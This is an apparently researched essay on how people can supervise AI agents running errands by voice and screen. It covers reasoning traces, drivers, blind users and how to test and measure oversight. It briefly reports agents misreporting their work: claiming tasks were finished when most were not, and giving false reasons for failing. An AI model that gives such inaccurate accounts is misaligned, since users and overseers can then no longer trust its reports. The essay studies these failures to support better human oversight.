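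The trace for the dinner would probably read: "Searched for restaurants near the station. Found a table for four. Entered the date and time. Submitted the form. Sent Ana a message." An assistant that chose the wrong station, the wrong Friday and the wrong Ana could produce the same list. A good plan still matters, since an agent that never looked for a restaurant can't have booked a sensible one.

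A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little such a list should reassure anyone. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, and a sensible-looking list accompanies 95% of correct bookings and 90% of wrong ones. The chance that the booking is correct after seeing the list is

0.90 × 0.95 / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 90.5%.

Reading the list raises the chance that the booking is correct by half a percentage point. Suppose the user instead compares the date on the restaurant's confirmation with the one they wanted. If the dates match for 99% of correct bookings but only 20% of wrong ones, where the mistake is in something other than the date, a match raises the chance to about 97.8%. Comparing the dates is faster than reading the list and gives much stronger evidence that the booking is correct.

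Explanations also seem to make people more trusting in general. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that they had crucial information the AI lacked. Showing its reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to between 81.3% and 81.7%, and short explanations raised it about as much as long ones. Similarly, only the user booking dinner knows which Ana is coming.

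People who already agree with an answer appear to examine its reasoning less. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people were less likely to detect errors when their agreement and trust were higher, and that they accepted missing steps because they assumed those steps were too obvious to mention. For example, an assistant might report "Chose the date" without explaining how it decided between two Fridays.

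Assistants might help people catch mistakes by also presenting the case against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), 41.9% of the answers that people accepted after reading a reasoning trace were wrong. Of the formats tested, explanations that gave points both for and against an answer led people to accept wrong answers least often. An assistant could say, "This place has a table at seven, but it's a 15-minute walk from Central Station." The experiments used questions and decisions rather than errands, so the effect on bookings is uncertain.

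Showing the same reasoning as a diagram may not help people catch more mistakes. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with a plain reasoning trace, and 16 or 17 with diagrams. The questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference, but the flowchart's poor result with Magentic-UI also gives little reason to expect diagrams to help.

Hiding the process would still be a mistake, because the trace often contains evidence of the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Software could search for these contradictions and put one line at the top of the screen, such as "The booking page shows December 11. You approved December 18."

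### Do requirements and assumptions work better than steps?

Showing requirements and assumptions is a reasonable response to these problems because it directs attention to the result. The experiments with Magentic-UI give this approach mixed support. The specification did better than the flowchart, but adding it to the full trace did not help people catch more errors.

The dinner booking suggests why the results might be mixed. Suppose that on Friday, December 11, the user asks for a table on "Friday", meaning the 18th, but the assistant books one for the 11th. It may have misunderstood "Friday" or clicked the wrong day.

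| Display | If the assistant misunderstood "Friday" | If it clicked the wrong day |
|---|---|---|
| Step | "Entered the date" | "Entered the date" |
| Requirement, checked off from the agent's report | "Friday at seven", with a green check mark | "Friday at seven", with a green check mark |
| Assumption | "Friday" means December 11 | "Friday" means December 18 |
| Restaurant's confirmation | December 11 | December 11 |

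The user can't detect either mistake from the step or the requirement. The assumption reveals the misunderstanding, but it makes the wrong click harder to suspect because it shows the date the user wanted. Only the confirmation reveals both mistakes, provided the user compares it with what they meant. The confirmation doesn't show which Ana received the message, so the user also needs to see the sent message with her full name.

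Participants liked the lists of assumptions and used them to find errors. They also wanted to change assumptions they disagreed with, which the study's interface didn't allow. But the researchers wrote those lists by hand, and lists written by software may leave out the assumption that matters.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could find decisions by coding agents that users later objected to. The best of eight models scored about 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with a tool that organized the evidence for it. An incomplete list of these decisions could be worse than none if people assume it is complete. Two participants in the Magentic-UI experiment worried that a list with few or no assumptions was incomplete.

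For a common errand, the designer can choose in advance what to list instead of leaving the choice to the model. A booking could always show the date, time, place, number of people, cost and recipient, whether or not the assistant flags them as doubtful. Each value should appear with its source beside it, such as "December 11, from the restaurant's confirmation".

### What carries over to voice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who typed requests or received written tasks. The gap between an agent's report and the actual state should also exist with voice assistants, since it arises after the assistant has received the request. A process that seems sensible may be even more persuasive when spoken. For example, "I found a place near the station, booked it for Friday and let Ana know" sounds complete but omits the details that could be wrong.

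Some of these results may understate how often people would catch mistakes in a short errand. Finding the aquarium mistake required research, and finding the silent defects required reading or testing code, whereas a booking has only a few details to compare. People also care more about their own dinner booking than about a question from a researcher.

In other respects, voice could make verification harder. Participants in the Magentic-UI experiments and the programming study could reread the written task, but someone who has spoken a request has to remember it, possibly hours later. The result screen should therefore show the request in the user's own words above the restaurant's confirmation.

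Participants in these studies also knew they were there to judge the agent's work. In the final Magentic-UI experiment, they spent nearly four minutes on each answer, which is longer than it can take to book a restaurant yourself. Several said they wouldn't check that carefully in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

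## Supervising without looking at a screen

Almost every check described so far requires the user to look at a screen, but many people use voice because they can't. Drivers have to watch the road, cooks have wet hands and a pan on the stove, and walkers may have the phone in a pocket. Blind people can't see the screen, and people with low vision may see only a small, magnified part of it.

| User | What they miss if it appears only on the screen | What could replace it |
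|---|---|---|
| Driver | The draft to Ana, and anything else that takes more than a glance | A short spoken summary now, and the draft once the car is parked |
| Cook | Changes that appear while they watch the pan, and buttons they can't touch | Text large enough to read across the kitchen, and spoken controls |
| Walker | A question waiting on a phone in a pocket | A vibration, then the question through earphones |
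| Blind or low-vision user | A choice or mistake shown only by a picture, a color or a position | Text and labeled buttons that work with a screen reader or magnifier |

The suggestions for cooks and walkers are untested guesses. There is more evidence about drivers and blind users.

### What a driver has time to read

Voluntary guidelines from the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2013), recommend that drivers be able to complete a task on a car's built-in display with glances of 2 seconds or less, totaling no more than 12 seconds. While the car is moving, it should disable any task that takes longer. Some features should be unavailable to drivers however little time they take, including video, scrolling text, and typing or reading messages. Simple navigation maps are acceptable, and so are images that help a driver make a selection, if the images disappear afterwards.

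Texting shows why the agency set limits. It took drivers' eyes off the road for an average of 23.3 seconds in total and doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

These limits rule out much of what the screen would show for the dinner errand. By the earlier estimates, the one-line booking summary takes 3 seconds to read, or two glances. The table of five restaurants takes 10 seconds, nearly all the time allowed, and a driver would need longer because of having to find their place again after each glance. A driver shouldn't read the draft to Ana at all, though photos of the two Anas might be acceptable.

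NHTSA (2016) proposed similar guidelines for phones, including a "Driver Mode" that limits what people can do on the phone while driving. The agency also planned guidelines for voice systems but has not published any, so it has set no limit on how demanding a spoken conversation with an assistant may be.

### The mental load of talking

Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, measured the cognitive demand of talking to an in-car assistant while driving on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 drivers, aiming for usable data from 24. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button worn on one finger. Drivers miss more vibrations when their minds are busier.

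| Task while driving | Vibrations missed |
|---|---|
| Following directions on the car's screen | 28.7% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% |
| One question to Gemini Live | 44.5% |
| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43.0% |
| Checking sums while memorizing words | 52.3% |

Talking to Gemini was about as demanding as a phone call, and it didn't become more demanding over conversations of up to six minutes. Glances at the screen averaged well under 2 seconds in every condition.

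Monk and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, conclude that voice-driven assistants are safe to use in cars. They rely on studies of everyday driving, which found no higher crash risk during phone conversations. In experiments, conversation does slow drivers' reactions, but drivers may compensate by slowing down or pausing the conversation when traffic gets difficult.

The drivers in this study chatted about topics they chose and had no work to supervise. Someone comparing five restaurants by ear has to remember the earlier ones while listening to the later ones, and this may be more like the word-memory task than a phone call. An assistant should probably offer a driver one or two options at a time.

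### Multiple resource theory

The case for using voice in a car draws on multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people have several partly separate pools of mental capacity, which differ by sense (sight or hearing), type of information (spatial or verbal), and stage (perceiving and thinking, or responding). Two tasks interfere less when they use different pools. Steering uses sight, spatial judgment and the hands, while conversation uses hearing, words and speech, so talking should interfere with steering less than reading or typing does.

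But talking can still interfere with a task that requires neither hearing nor speech. Drivers who had to press a button when they felt a vibration missed about one and a half times as many vibrations while talking. Tasks seem to share some mental capacity whichever senses they use.

Using a different sense for each task also doesn't help much if both tasks involve words. A cook who reads a message while the assistant describes a restaurant may not follow either. Two voices compete even more directly, for example when the assistant starts talking over a passenger.

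### When a car assistant should speak

Frequent updates made short waits feel faster in the car mock-up described earlier, but an assistant that speaks at a bad moment can be a nuisance. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two ways of timing announcements. Its 41 participants rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone.

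One version announced every event immediately. The other announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds to report a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and said nothing about a pedestrian crossing, a work zone or a mild slowdown. The researchers had chosen these responses in advance.

| Average rating out of 7 | Announce everything | Announce selectively |
|---|---|---|
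| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Usefulness fell significantly only when the car didn't mention an event. Delayed messages were about as useful as immediate ones and less disruptive. Some participants took silence as sensible restraint, but one said it "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

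Drivers have less attention to spare than these passengers, so the results are only a rough guide. It is also riskier for the assistant to stay silent about errands than about events on the road, because a passenger can see a pedestrian through the windshield but can't see that the assistant has booked the wrong Friday. The assistant can wait until the driver has passed a junction to report the booking, but it should still report it.

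### How much drivers want a car to do

Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, surveyed 126 people with driving licenses, mostly in Germany, about 14 things a car might do. Participants chose from five levels of autonomy:

- 0: the user acts without help
- 1: the user acts, with suggestions from the car
- 2: the car acts after the user approves
- 3: the car acts unless the user objects
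- 4: the car acts alone

The average preferred level of autonomy was 2.77 for weather updates, 1.72 for navigation, 1.25 for phone calls, 1.15 for text messages and 0.53 for starting a movie. People generally wanted less autonomy where they saw a risk to their safety, privacy or social standing. By this measure, many drivers would want to approve the message to Ana or write it themselves.

A single default won't suit everyone, though. Differences between the functions explained only 20% of the variation in preferences, and differences between people another 20%. The rest came from individuals' views about particular functions, and from noise. The survey didn't specify a situation, so it can't show whether people would delegate more in heavy traffic.

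Level 3 has the same weakness as implicit confirmation, since a driver busy with a junction may not be able to object in time.

### Choices that blind users don't hear about

Blind people often use a screen reader, software that speaks the text and controls on a page or sends them to a braille display. Because it presents them one after another, a complicated page can take a long time to get through. An agent could save much of that time, but it can also make choices without the user knowing there was anything to choose.

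In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first studied this problem with four blind or low-vision people, who used an open-source browser agent called TaxyAI for a week, typing their commands. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks, but the researchers found it had finished only 189 correctly.

| What happened in tasks the agent reported as finished | Tasks |
|---|---|
| It finished correctly | 189 |
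| It made a mistake while carrying out the task | 113 |
| The command left out something important, and the agent didn't ask | 107 |
| Several options fit the command, and the agent picked one | 75 |

The last two rows cover 182 tasks in which the agent made or skipped a decision that belonged to the user. One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavors had the same price but different ratings, and the agent put one in the cart without mentioning the others. Participants interviewed later about such cases had been unaware of the alternatives 95% of the time. A sighted shopper might have noticed the other flavors on the page.

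The participants still valued the agent. It took about 42 seconds per task, compared with 217 seconds when they used only a screen reader.

### How Morae decides to pause

Morae is a modified version of TaxyAI that tries to find these decisions and hand them back to the user. At each step, GPT-4o receives the command, a screenshot, a simplified version of the page's code and a record of the agent's earlier actions. Morae then works through three stages:

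1. It carries out any *critical actions*, which apply the user's stated preferences or reveal details needed for a choice. Sorting products by price is one example.
2. It generates questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several options match or whether the command left something out. It answers each one "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important".
3. If no answer is "yes", it continues. If at least one is, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to make an informed choice. It pauses if it does and gathers more details if it doesn't.

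For the restaurant request, Morae would first look for tables for four at seven. If three restaurants near the station had one, it would collect their prices and cuisines before pausing to ask the user to choose, so that the user had more than their names to compare.

When Morae pauses, it creates a small form with headings, labels and buttons that work with a screen reader. It plays different sounds for clicking, typing, asking a question and completing an action. Afterwards, the user can have a second AI model check the result. Morae can also explain how to do a task with the user's screen reader, which helps when the agent fails.

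### How well Morae worked

Peng and colleagues tested the pausing method on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator and with a version of the agent that they simply told to pause when the user's preference was unclear.

| Measure | Told to pause | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that needed a pause | 18.0% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
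| Success on tasks that didn't | 33.1% | 55.5% | 44.8% |
| Share of needed pauses it made | 18.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Share of its pauses that were correct | 60.0% | 58.7% | 59.7% |

When told to pause, the model still missed four in five necessary pauses. Morae missed three in ten, and about four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. Its overall success rate was only slightly higher than Operator's (55.2% compared with 53.1%), because it did worse when there was nothing to ask.

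Ten other blind or low-vision people then used all three agents in two-hour remote sessions. They did nine tasks, such as adding the highest-rated beer to a cart, across a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor.

| Average | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
| Completion time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
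| Self-rated awareness of results, out of 7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it took about 50% longer than Operator. Most of the extra time went into making choices. Participants also chose a wider variety of options with Morae, which suggests that the other agents had been choosing for them.

The study didn't test whether people noticed when Morae was wrong, and more than a third of the tasks still failed. The tasks came from the technical test, where half involved the kind of choice Morae was built to find. For everyday errands with fewer choices, its unnecessary pauses might matter more. One participant was comfortable with fewer pauses but thought other blind users might want more, and suggested letting people set how often it pauses.

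### Why a live view can be useless

Operator ran its browser on a remote computer and streamed pictures of it to the user. A sighted person could watch the calendar change, but a screen reader couldn't read the page because the stream didn't include its text and controls. Participants found Operator easy to instruct, but they couldn't inspect its work independently and had to trust its reports. Morae runs in the user's own browser, so people can read the page with the screen reader they already use.

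The problem extends beyond Operator. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note that existing computer-use agents often require people to monitor them visually. They built OLLA, which lets blind users give commands, follow progress and review actions with a screen reader. Because OLLA doesn't change the underlying agent, developers can make an existing agent accessible without rebuilding it.

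Eight blind people used OLLA for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in programs such as Word and Excel. With GPT-5 as the agent, it completed 52.5% of them. Another 34% ended partway through, after about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average. Current models are much more capable, but when a task does end half-finished, a user who hears only "I couldn't finish" doesn't know what has changed. The assistant should say what it did and didn't do, for example that it booked the table but didn't message Ana.

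The agent also gave false reasons for failing. In one case it reported that Word had no custom margin setting, when it had failed to find the setting. Some participants stopped trying similar tasks after repeated failures, and some avoided using the agent for banking or passwords.

### A human helper and a voice assistant

Blind people also use assistants with cameras to check things in the physical world. For *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues filmed a blind woman in Denmark, whom they call Laura, looking for a stain on her blanket. She first tried ChatGPT's voice mode with the phone's camera, then called a sighted volunteer through the app Be My Eyes.

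ChatGPT told Laura that the area on camera looked clean and that she was "good to go". She moved the phone, asked again and got a similar answer. This happened four times. ChatGPT never asked for a better view or suggested where to point the camera, and it spoke only after she did.

The volunteer didn't see a stain at first either, but she kept looking. She asked Laura to move back, then had her touch the camera and put her hand on the bed directly under it, so they both knew where the camera was pointing. She told Laura to move her hand to the right and said "right there" when it reached the spot.

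This case involves one person doing one task, which she had already tried once before the volunteer joined. The version of ChatGPT she used was turn-based, so it could comment on what it saw only right after she spoke. Newer systems that process video continuously might be able to comment unprompted. Rudaz and colleagues question how much initiative such an assistant should take, since it would be deciding what deserves the user's attention.

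Even an assistant that waits for its turn could have helped more by saying what it couldn't see. Likewise, an assistant checking a booking could tell a blind user "I can see the confirmation, but the date is cut off" instead of "Everything looks fine", so that they have a reason to keep checking and aren't encouraged to stop.

### Steering speech by hand

Gestures and vibrations can replace some of what a screen does. Rajaram, Surale and colleagues (2025), in *Gesture and Audio-Haptic Guidance Techniques to Direct Conversations with Intelligent Voice Interfaces*, tested both at Meta. Fourteen people listened to an assistant through smart glasses. In one condition, they controlled it only by voice, using the wake phrase "Hey Roger". In the other, they could also use a ring that detected finger taps and wrist movements. A wristband vibrated to confirm their gestures or mark keywords they could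 explore. Participants learned about an unfamiliar topic and prepared for a meeting, in conversations of two minutes each.

People interrupted the assistant 58 times with gestures available and 8 times with voice alone. Several felt it was rude to talk over the assistant, even when it was repeating itself, and a tap let them avoid that. Part of the difference may come from the wake phrase, which full-duplex assistants don't need in the middle of a conversation.

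But participants rated the voice-only version as more likable and less mentally demanding. Several said the vibrations put them under time pressure, and one felt "in a chase" with the system. Another described it as multitasking between hearing and feeling, which fits the limits of multiple resource theory. People also kept using gestures when a spoken correction would have worked better. They had only just learned the gestures and may have needed more practice.

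For an assistant that acts on a user's behalf, gestures seem best suited to pausing, repeating and stopping. They are a poor way to approve a booking because participants sometimes confused the two tap positions, and one triggered taps by accident while resting their hands. Some were also unsure how the assistant had interpreted a gesture, so the wristband should confirm that it received the tap, and the assistant should say what it did, for example "Paused before sending to Ana."

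### Choosing a substitute for the screen

A spoken summary should be short, with more detail on request, but users can only request details they know exist. With a few more words, "I found a table at Trattoria Lucia" can become "Three places have a table at seven, and Trattoria Lucia is the closest", which lets the user know there are other options.

Listening is a weak way to catch errors, as the dictation experiments showed for both blind and sighted people. The assistant may need to spell out names that sound alike. Blind users should also be able to review the details at their own pace with a screen reader or in braille.

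A vibration can signal to a walker that the assistant needs an answer, but not details such as which Friday the assistant has booked. One pattern for "I need an answer" and perhaps another for "I've stopped" are probably enough. The assistant should hold its question until the user asks for it, so that the vibration doesn't create the time pressure that Rajaram and colleagues found.

Anything on the screen should also exist as text that assistive software can read. A map pin needs a description such as "four minutes' walk from Central Station", and a yellow status light needs the words "Stuck on the calendar". If the assistant works in a remote browser, it should provide the text of the confirmation page as well as a picture of it.

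An assistant can delay consequential steps until the user can check them. A driver's assistant could book a table with free cancellation right away and hold the message to Ana until the car is parked. For a blind user, the hold should end when they have reviewed the details in whatever way they prefer. If the approval button worked only by sight, they couldn't approve the step themselves.

Waiting can also have a downside. If the restaurant will hold the table for only ten minutes, the assistant should tell the driver, who can then decide whether to pull over or let the table go.

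## Testing whether users can supervise a design

Users can like a design even if it doesn't help them notice mistakes, such as the assistant choosing the wrong Friday. To find out whether it helps, designers have to give people an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, then measure which ones they notice and correct.

Regulators also need to check whether people can supervise an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and medicine, and halt them with a stop button or similar control. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist, which costs little but could pass a system because it has a stop button, even if nobody presses it in time. Or researchers can have people oversee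 the system and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override them correctly. This takes more time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another setting. One compromise is to use the checklist first and test with people only where it leaves doubt.

A restaurant assistant is easier to test than a medical one, because each errand takes minutes and has a known right result.

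### Seeding the errors

The first step is to list the errors that would matter in real use and build each one into an otherwise normal run.

| Seeded error | How to stage it | What counts as a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | The assistant books December 11 when the user means the 18th | The restaurant's record shows the 18th |
| Wrong person | It addresses the message to the other Ana | The right Ana gets the message and the other gets nothing |
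| Wrong place | It books near North Station instead of Central | There is one booking, near Central |
| False completion | It says "You're booked" when it has only sent a request | The user finds out that the restaurant hasn't confirmed |

The restaurants and contacts should be fake, so that a missed error harms nobody. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with a similar precaution. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text was fake, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

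Some errors are much harder to spot than others. The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues showed this, though their pilot sessions hadn't revealed it. Each error should therefore appear equally often with each design, or the design whose errors are easiest to spot will look best.

Other runs should contain no error, because otherwise people could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The proportion of runs with errors also matters. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students checking images of blood cells missed 51% of the cancerous ones when only 10% of the images showed cancer. They missed fewer when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms. A trial in which half of the bookings are wrong will probably make users look more vigilant than they would be with a good assistant.

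An error in every tenth run would be more realistic, but each participant would then need 60 runs to encounter six errors. Six errors in 24 runs is a workable compromise and takes about 50 minutes at two minutes per run.

Anthropic's test, by contrast, included just one dangerous command per person. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and programmers may do better with code they care about. Still, the decline suggests that a short trial can overestimate how well people supervise in long sessions.

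### Groups and second tasks

Designers should randomly assign people to voice only, screen only or both. People in the screen-only group still speak their requests but read the replies. All three groups should use the same assistant, making the same errors at the same points. The voice-only version has to say the date and the recipient aloud, because people can't notice errors in details they never hear. Comparing the three groups shows what the screen adds, which the car experiment by Kirmayr and colleagues couldn't do.

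The groups also need identical instructions. In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that how well people detected errors depended on what they had learned beforehand and on how the information looked during the task. Participants should know that the assistant can make mistakes, but not which ones or how often. They shouldn't have a written copy of the request to look at, since real users have to remember what they meant. Letting them choose the date and the guest would make the errand feel more like their own.

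If people will use the assistant while cooking or working, the trial should include a second task and score it. Otherwise a design could do well just by drawing users' attention away from that task.

The Sidekick study by Chang and colleagues is a useful model. Participants did both tasks by hand in the first and last sessions, which gave the researchers a baseline and let them check for effects of practice and fatigue. The researchers varied the order of the three agent designs between participants. They also had to limit the penalty for spreadsheet errors, because people in the pilot studies avoided using the agent when the penalty was too large.

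### What to record

Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

- **Detection:** whether the user objects to the seeded error, changes it or asks about it.
- **False alarms:** whether the user objects to something that was right.
- **Time to intervene:** how long the user takes to act after the error first becomes visible or audible.
- **Successful correction:** whether the restaurant's records and Ana's inbox end up right, whatever the assistant announces.
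- **Confidence:** how sure the user is that the errand went as intended, before learning the result.

Average intervention times can mislead because they leave out everyone who never intervened. They are more useful when reported with the share of people who intervened before the assistant made the booking or sent the message.

Asking people how carefully they checked may be more informative than asking how confident they are. In the programming study, 16 people each caught one silent defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they caught. People also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they recognized the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). Eye tracking and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish catches from misses, so a trial can probably omit them.

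Knowing why people missed an error also helps designers choose a fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) identifies several conditions for effective oversight. People need the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They must then be able to act while their intervention can still work. A user who never heard the date needs a different fix from one who heard "the 11th" and thought it was right. If a user said "no, the 18th" just after the form went through, the assistant needs to wait longer before submitting it.

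### Why detection alone misleads

A user who objects to every booking catches every error but supervises badly. Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, how well people can tell wrong work from right work, from *response bias*, how readily they object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how people oversee AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, points out that accuracy can change because an overseer has become better at telling the difference or just more suspicious.

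The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The hit rate is the share of wrong runs in which the user objects, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for correct runs. A *d*′ of 0 means that people object equally often whether or not anything is wrong.

Suppose a trial compares two designs, and users will later make 100 bookings with each, of which 10 are wrong.

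| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| *d*′ | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Wrong bookings caught, out of 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Correct bookings questioned, out of 90 | 36 | 9 |

Design A has the higher detection rate, but its users catch only one more error than Design B's and make 27 more needless objections. Design B makes it easier to tell errors from correct actions. If its users objected as readily as A's, with a 40% false-alarm rate, its *d*′ of 1.8 implies that they would catch about 94% of errors.

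*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that how readily people should object depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a needless objection wastes 15 seconds and a missed error wastes 20 minutes, A's extra catch saves more time than its 27 false alarms waste. In that case, the designer should keep B's display and encourage its users to question more, for example by asking them to pick the date instead of approving it.

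Published results allow a similar calculation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people said there was an error in 15.5% of sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step and 69.0% of those with a contradiction. Their *d*′ was therefore about 0.7 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but Anthropic didn't report how often they refused harmless ones. If they refused 13.6% of those too, they couldn't tell the two kinds apart at all. If they refused 3%, their *d*′ was about 0.8.

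With only six errors per person, some participants will catch all of them, and *z* is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each person's number of hits and 1 to their number of trials with errors before calculating the hit rate, and to add the same amounts to their false alarms and trials without errors before calculating the false-alarm rate.

### How many people a trial needs

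Suppose people catch 50% of errors with one design and 70% with another. To have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

independent trials. Only runs with a seeded error count here, since nobody can detect an error in a correct run.

Several trials from one person aren't independent, because a careful person tends to be careful each time. With *m* trials per person and a correlation of *r* between them, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For six trials and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2. Each group then needs about 180 trials, or 30 people, so a study with three groups needs 90 people. Comparing every pair of groups, with a correction for making three comparisons, raises the total to about 120 people.

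Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 independent trials per group, or nearly 130 people in total at six trials each. The final Magentic-UI experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 wrong answers per design, which was probably too few to detect even an improvement from 50% to 70%.

Having each person use both designs requires far fewer participants, because differences between people largely cancel out. Under the same assumptions, 24 people who each encounter three errors per design could replace two groups of 30. But people learn from the first design they use, so the order should vary between participants, and nobody should be told which runs were wrong until the end.

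### Trust calibration

Trust in a system is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. Many studies just ask people how much they trust a system and treat a higher score as an improvement. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of calibrated trust to research on industrial automation, where operators had to decide when to rely on their tools. The usual test is to vary the system's reliability and see whether people's reliance changes with it.

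Calibration also applies within a single assistant, because its reliability can vary by task. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) emphasizes that users have to recognize when a system is unreliable and adapt. A trial could use an assistant that is nearly always right about dates but often picks the wrong contact. It could then measure whether users start to check the recipient more carefully, which a rating of overall trust would not show.

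Without feedback, people may not adjust their trust in an assistant at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer, and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the two were about equally persuasive, at 38% for the reliable chatbot and 48% for the unreliable one. A booking's date is easier to check than the answers to these questions, but a user who never opens the restaurant's confirmation may not get feedback until they arrive for dinner.

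Trust ratings can also stay the same when people supervise better or worse. People left fewer errors with Sidekick than with chat, yet they trusted the two about equally. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a confident tone made people flag fewer errors without changing their trust ratings. A confident voice might have the same effect, though that experiment used text.

A design that raises trust could still be an improvement if people had been rejecting good work. A study can test this by checking whether they accept more correct bookings without also accepting more wrong ones.

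### What product logs can add

After release, a company can use logs to count how often users correct a detail, undo an action or abandon a task. The logs cover far more people than a trial does and record real errands over months, so they can reveal rare problems and changes in habits.

But users can take the same action for different reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users may be better at noticing trouble, but they also let the agent run without approvals more often, which leaves more for them to interrupt. Claude classified about 32% of interruptions as supplying missing context or a correction, 17% as responses to the agent being slow or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user already had enough help.

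The biggest gap in logs is that they don't record the errors nobody noticed. In Anthropic's August figures, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Users clearly treat the two differently, but an approval rate doesn't measure how many errors they let through.

A company can estimate how many errors users miss by checking a random sample of finished tasks, with the users' consent. Suppose users correct 30 of 1,000 bookings, and each correction fixes a real error. The company compares a random 200 of the other 970 with what those users wanted and finds four wrong. That suggests users missed about 19 errors across the 970, so they caught roughly 60% of all errors. With only four errors in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be between about 40% and 85%, so the company should check more bookings before relying on the estimate.

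### Signs of a failing design

Some patterns in the logs are a reason to investigate, though each can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve faster than they could read | They no longer look at what they approve | They read the details as the form filled in |
| Users correct the same detail twice | The assistant misunderstood the correction, or the screen didn't show the change | They changed their minds |
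| Users find most errors after the booking or message has gone out | The preview hides the detail or appears too late | The restaurant changed the booking |
| Users refuse fewer actions as a session goes on | Their attention is fading | The riskier actions came first |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the problem in the first row. To detect it, designers need to measure the time between the last change on the screen and the user's approval. The one-line booking summary takes about 3 seconds to read, so an approval half a second after the date changes from the 18th to the 11th is a warning sign, even if the form has been open for a minute. In a voice-only design, the equivalent warning sign is a "yes" before the assistant has said the date.
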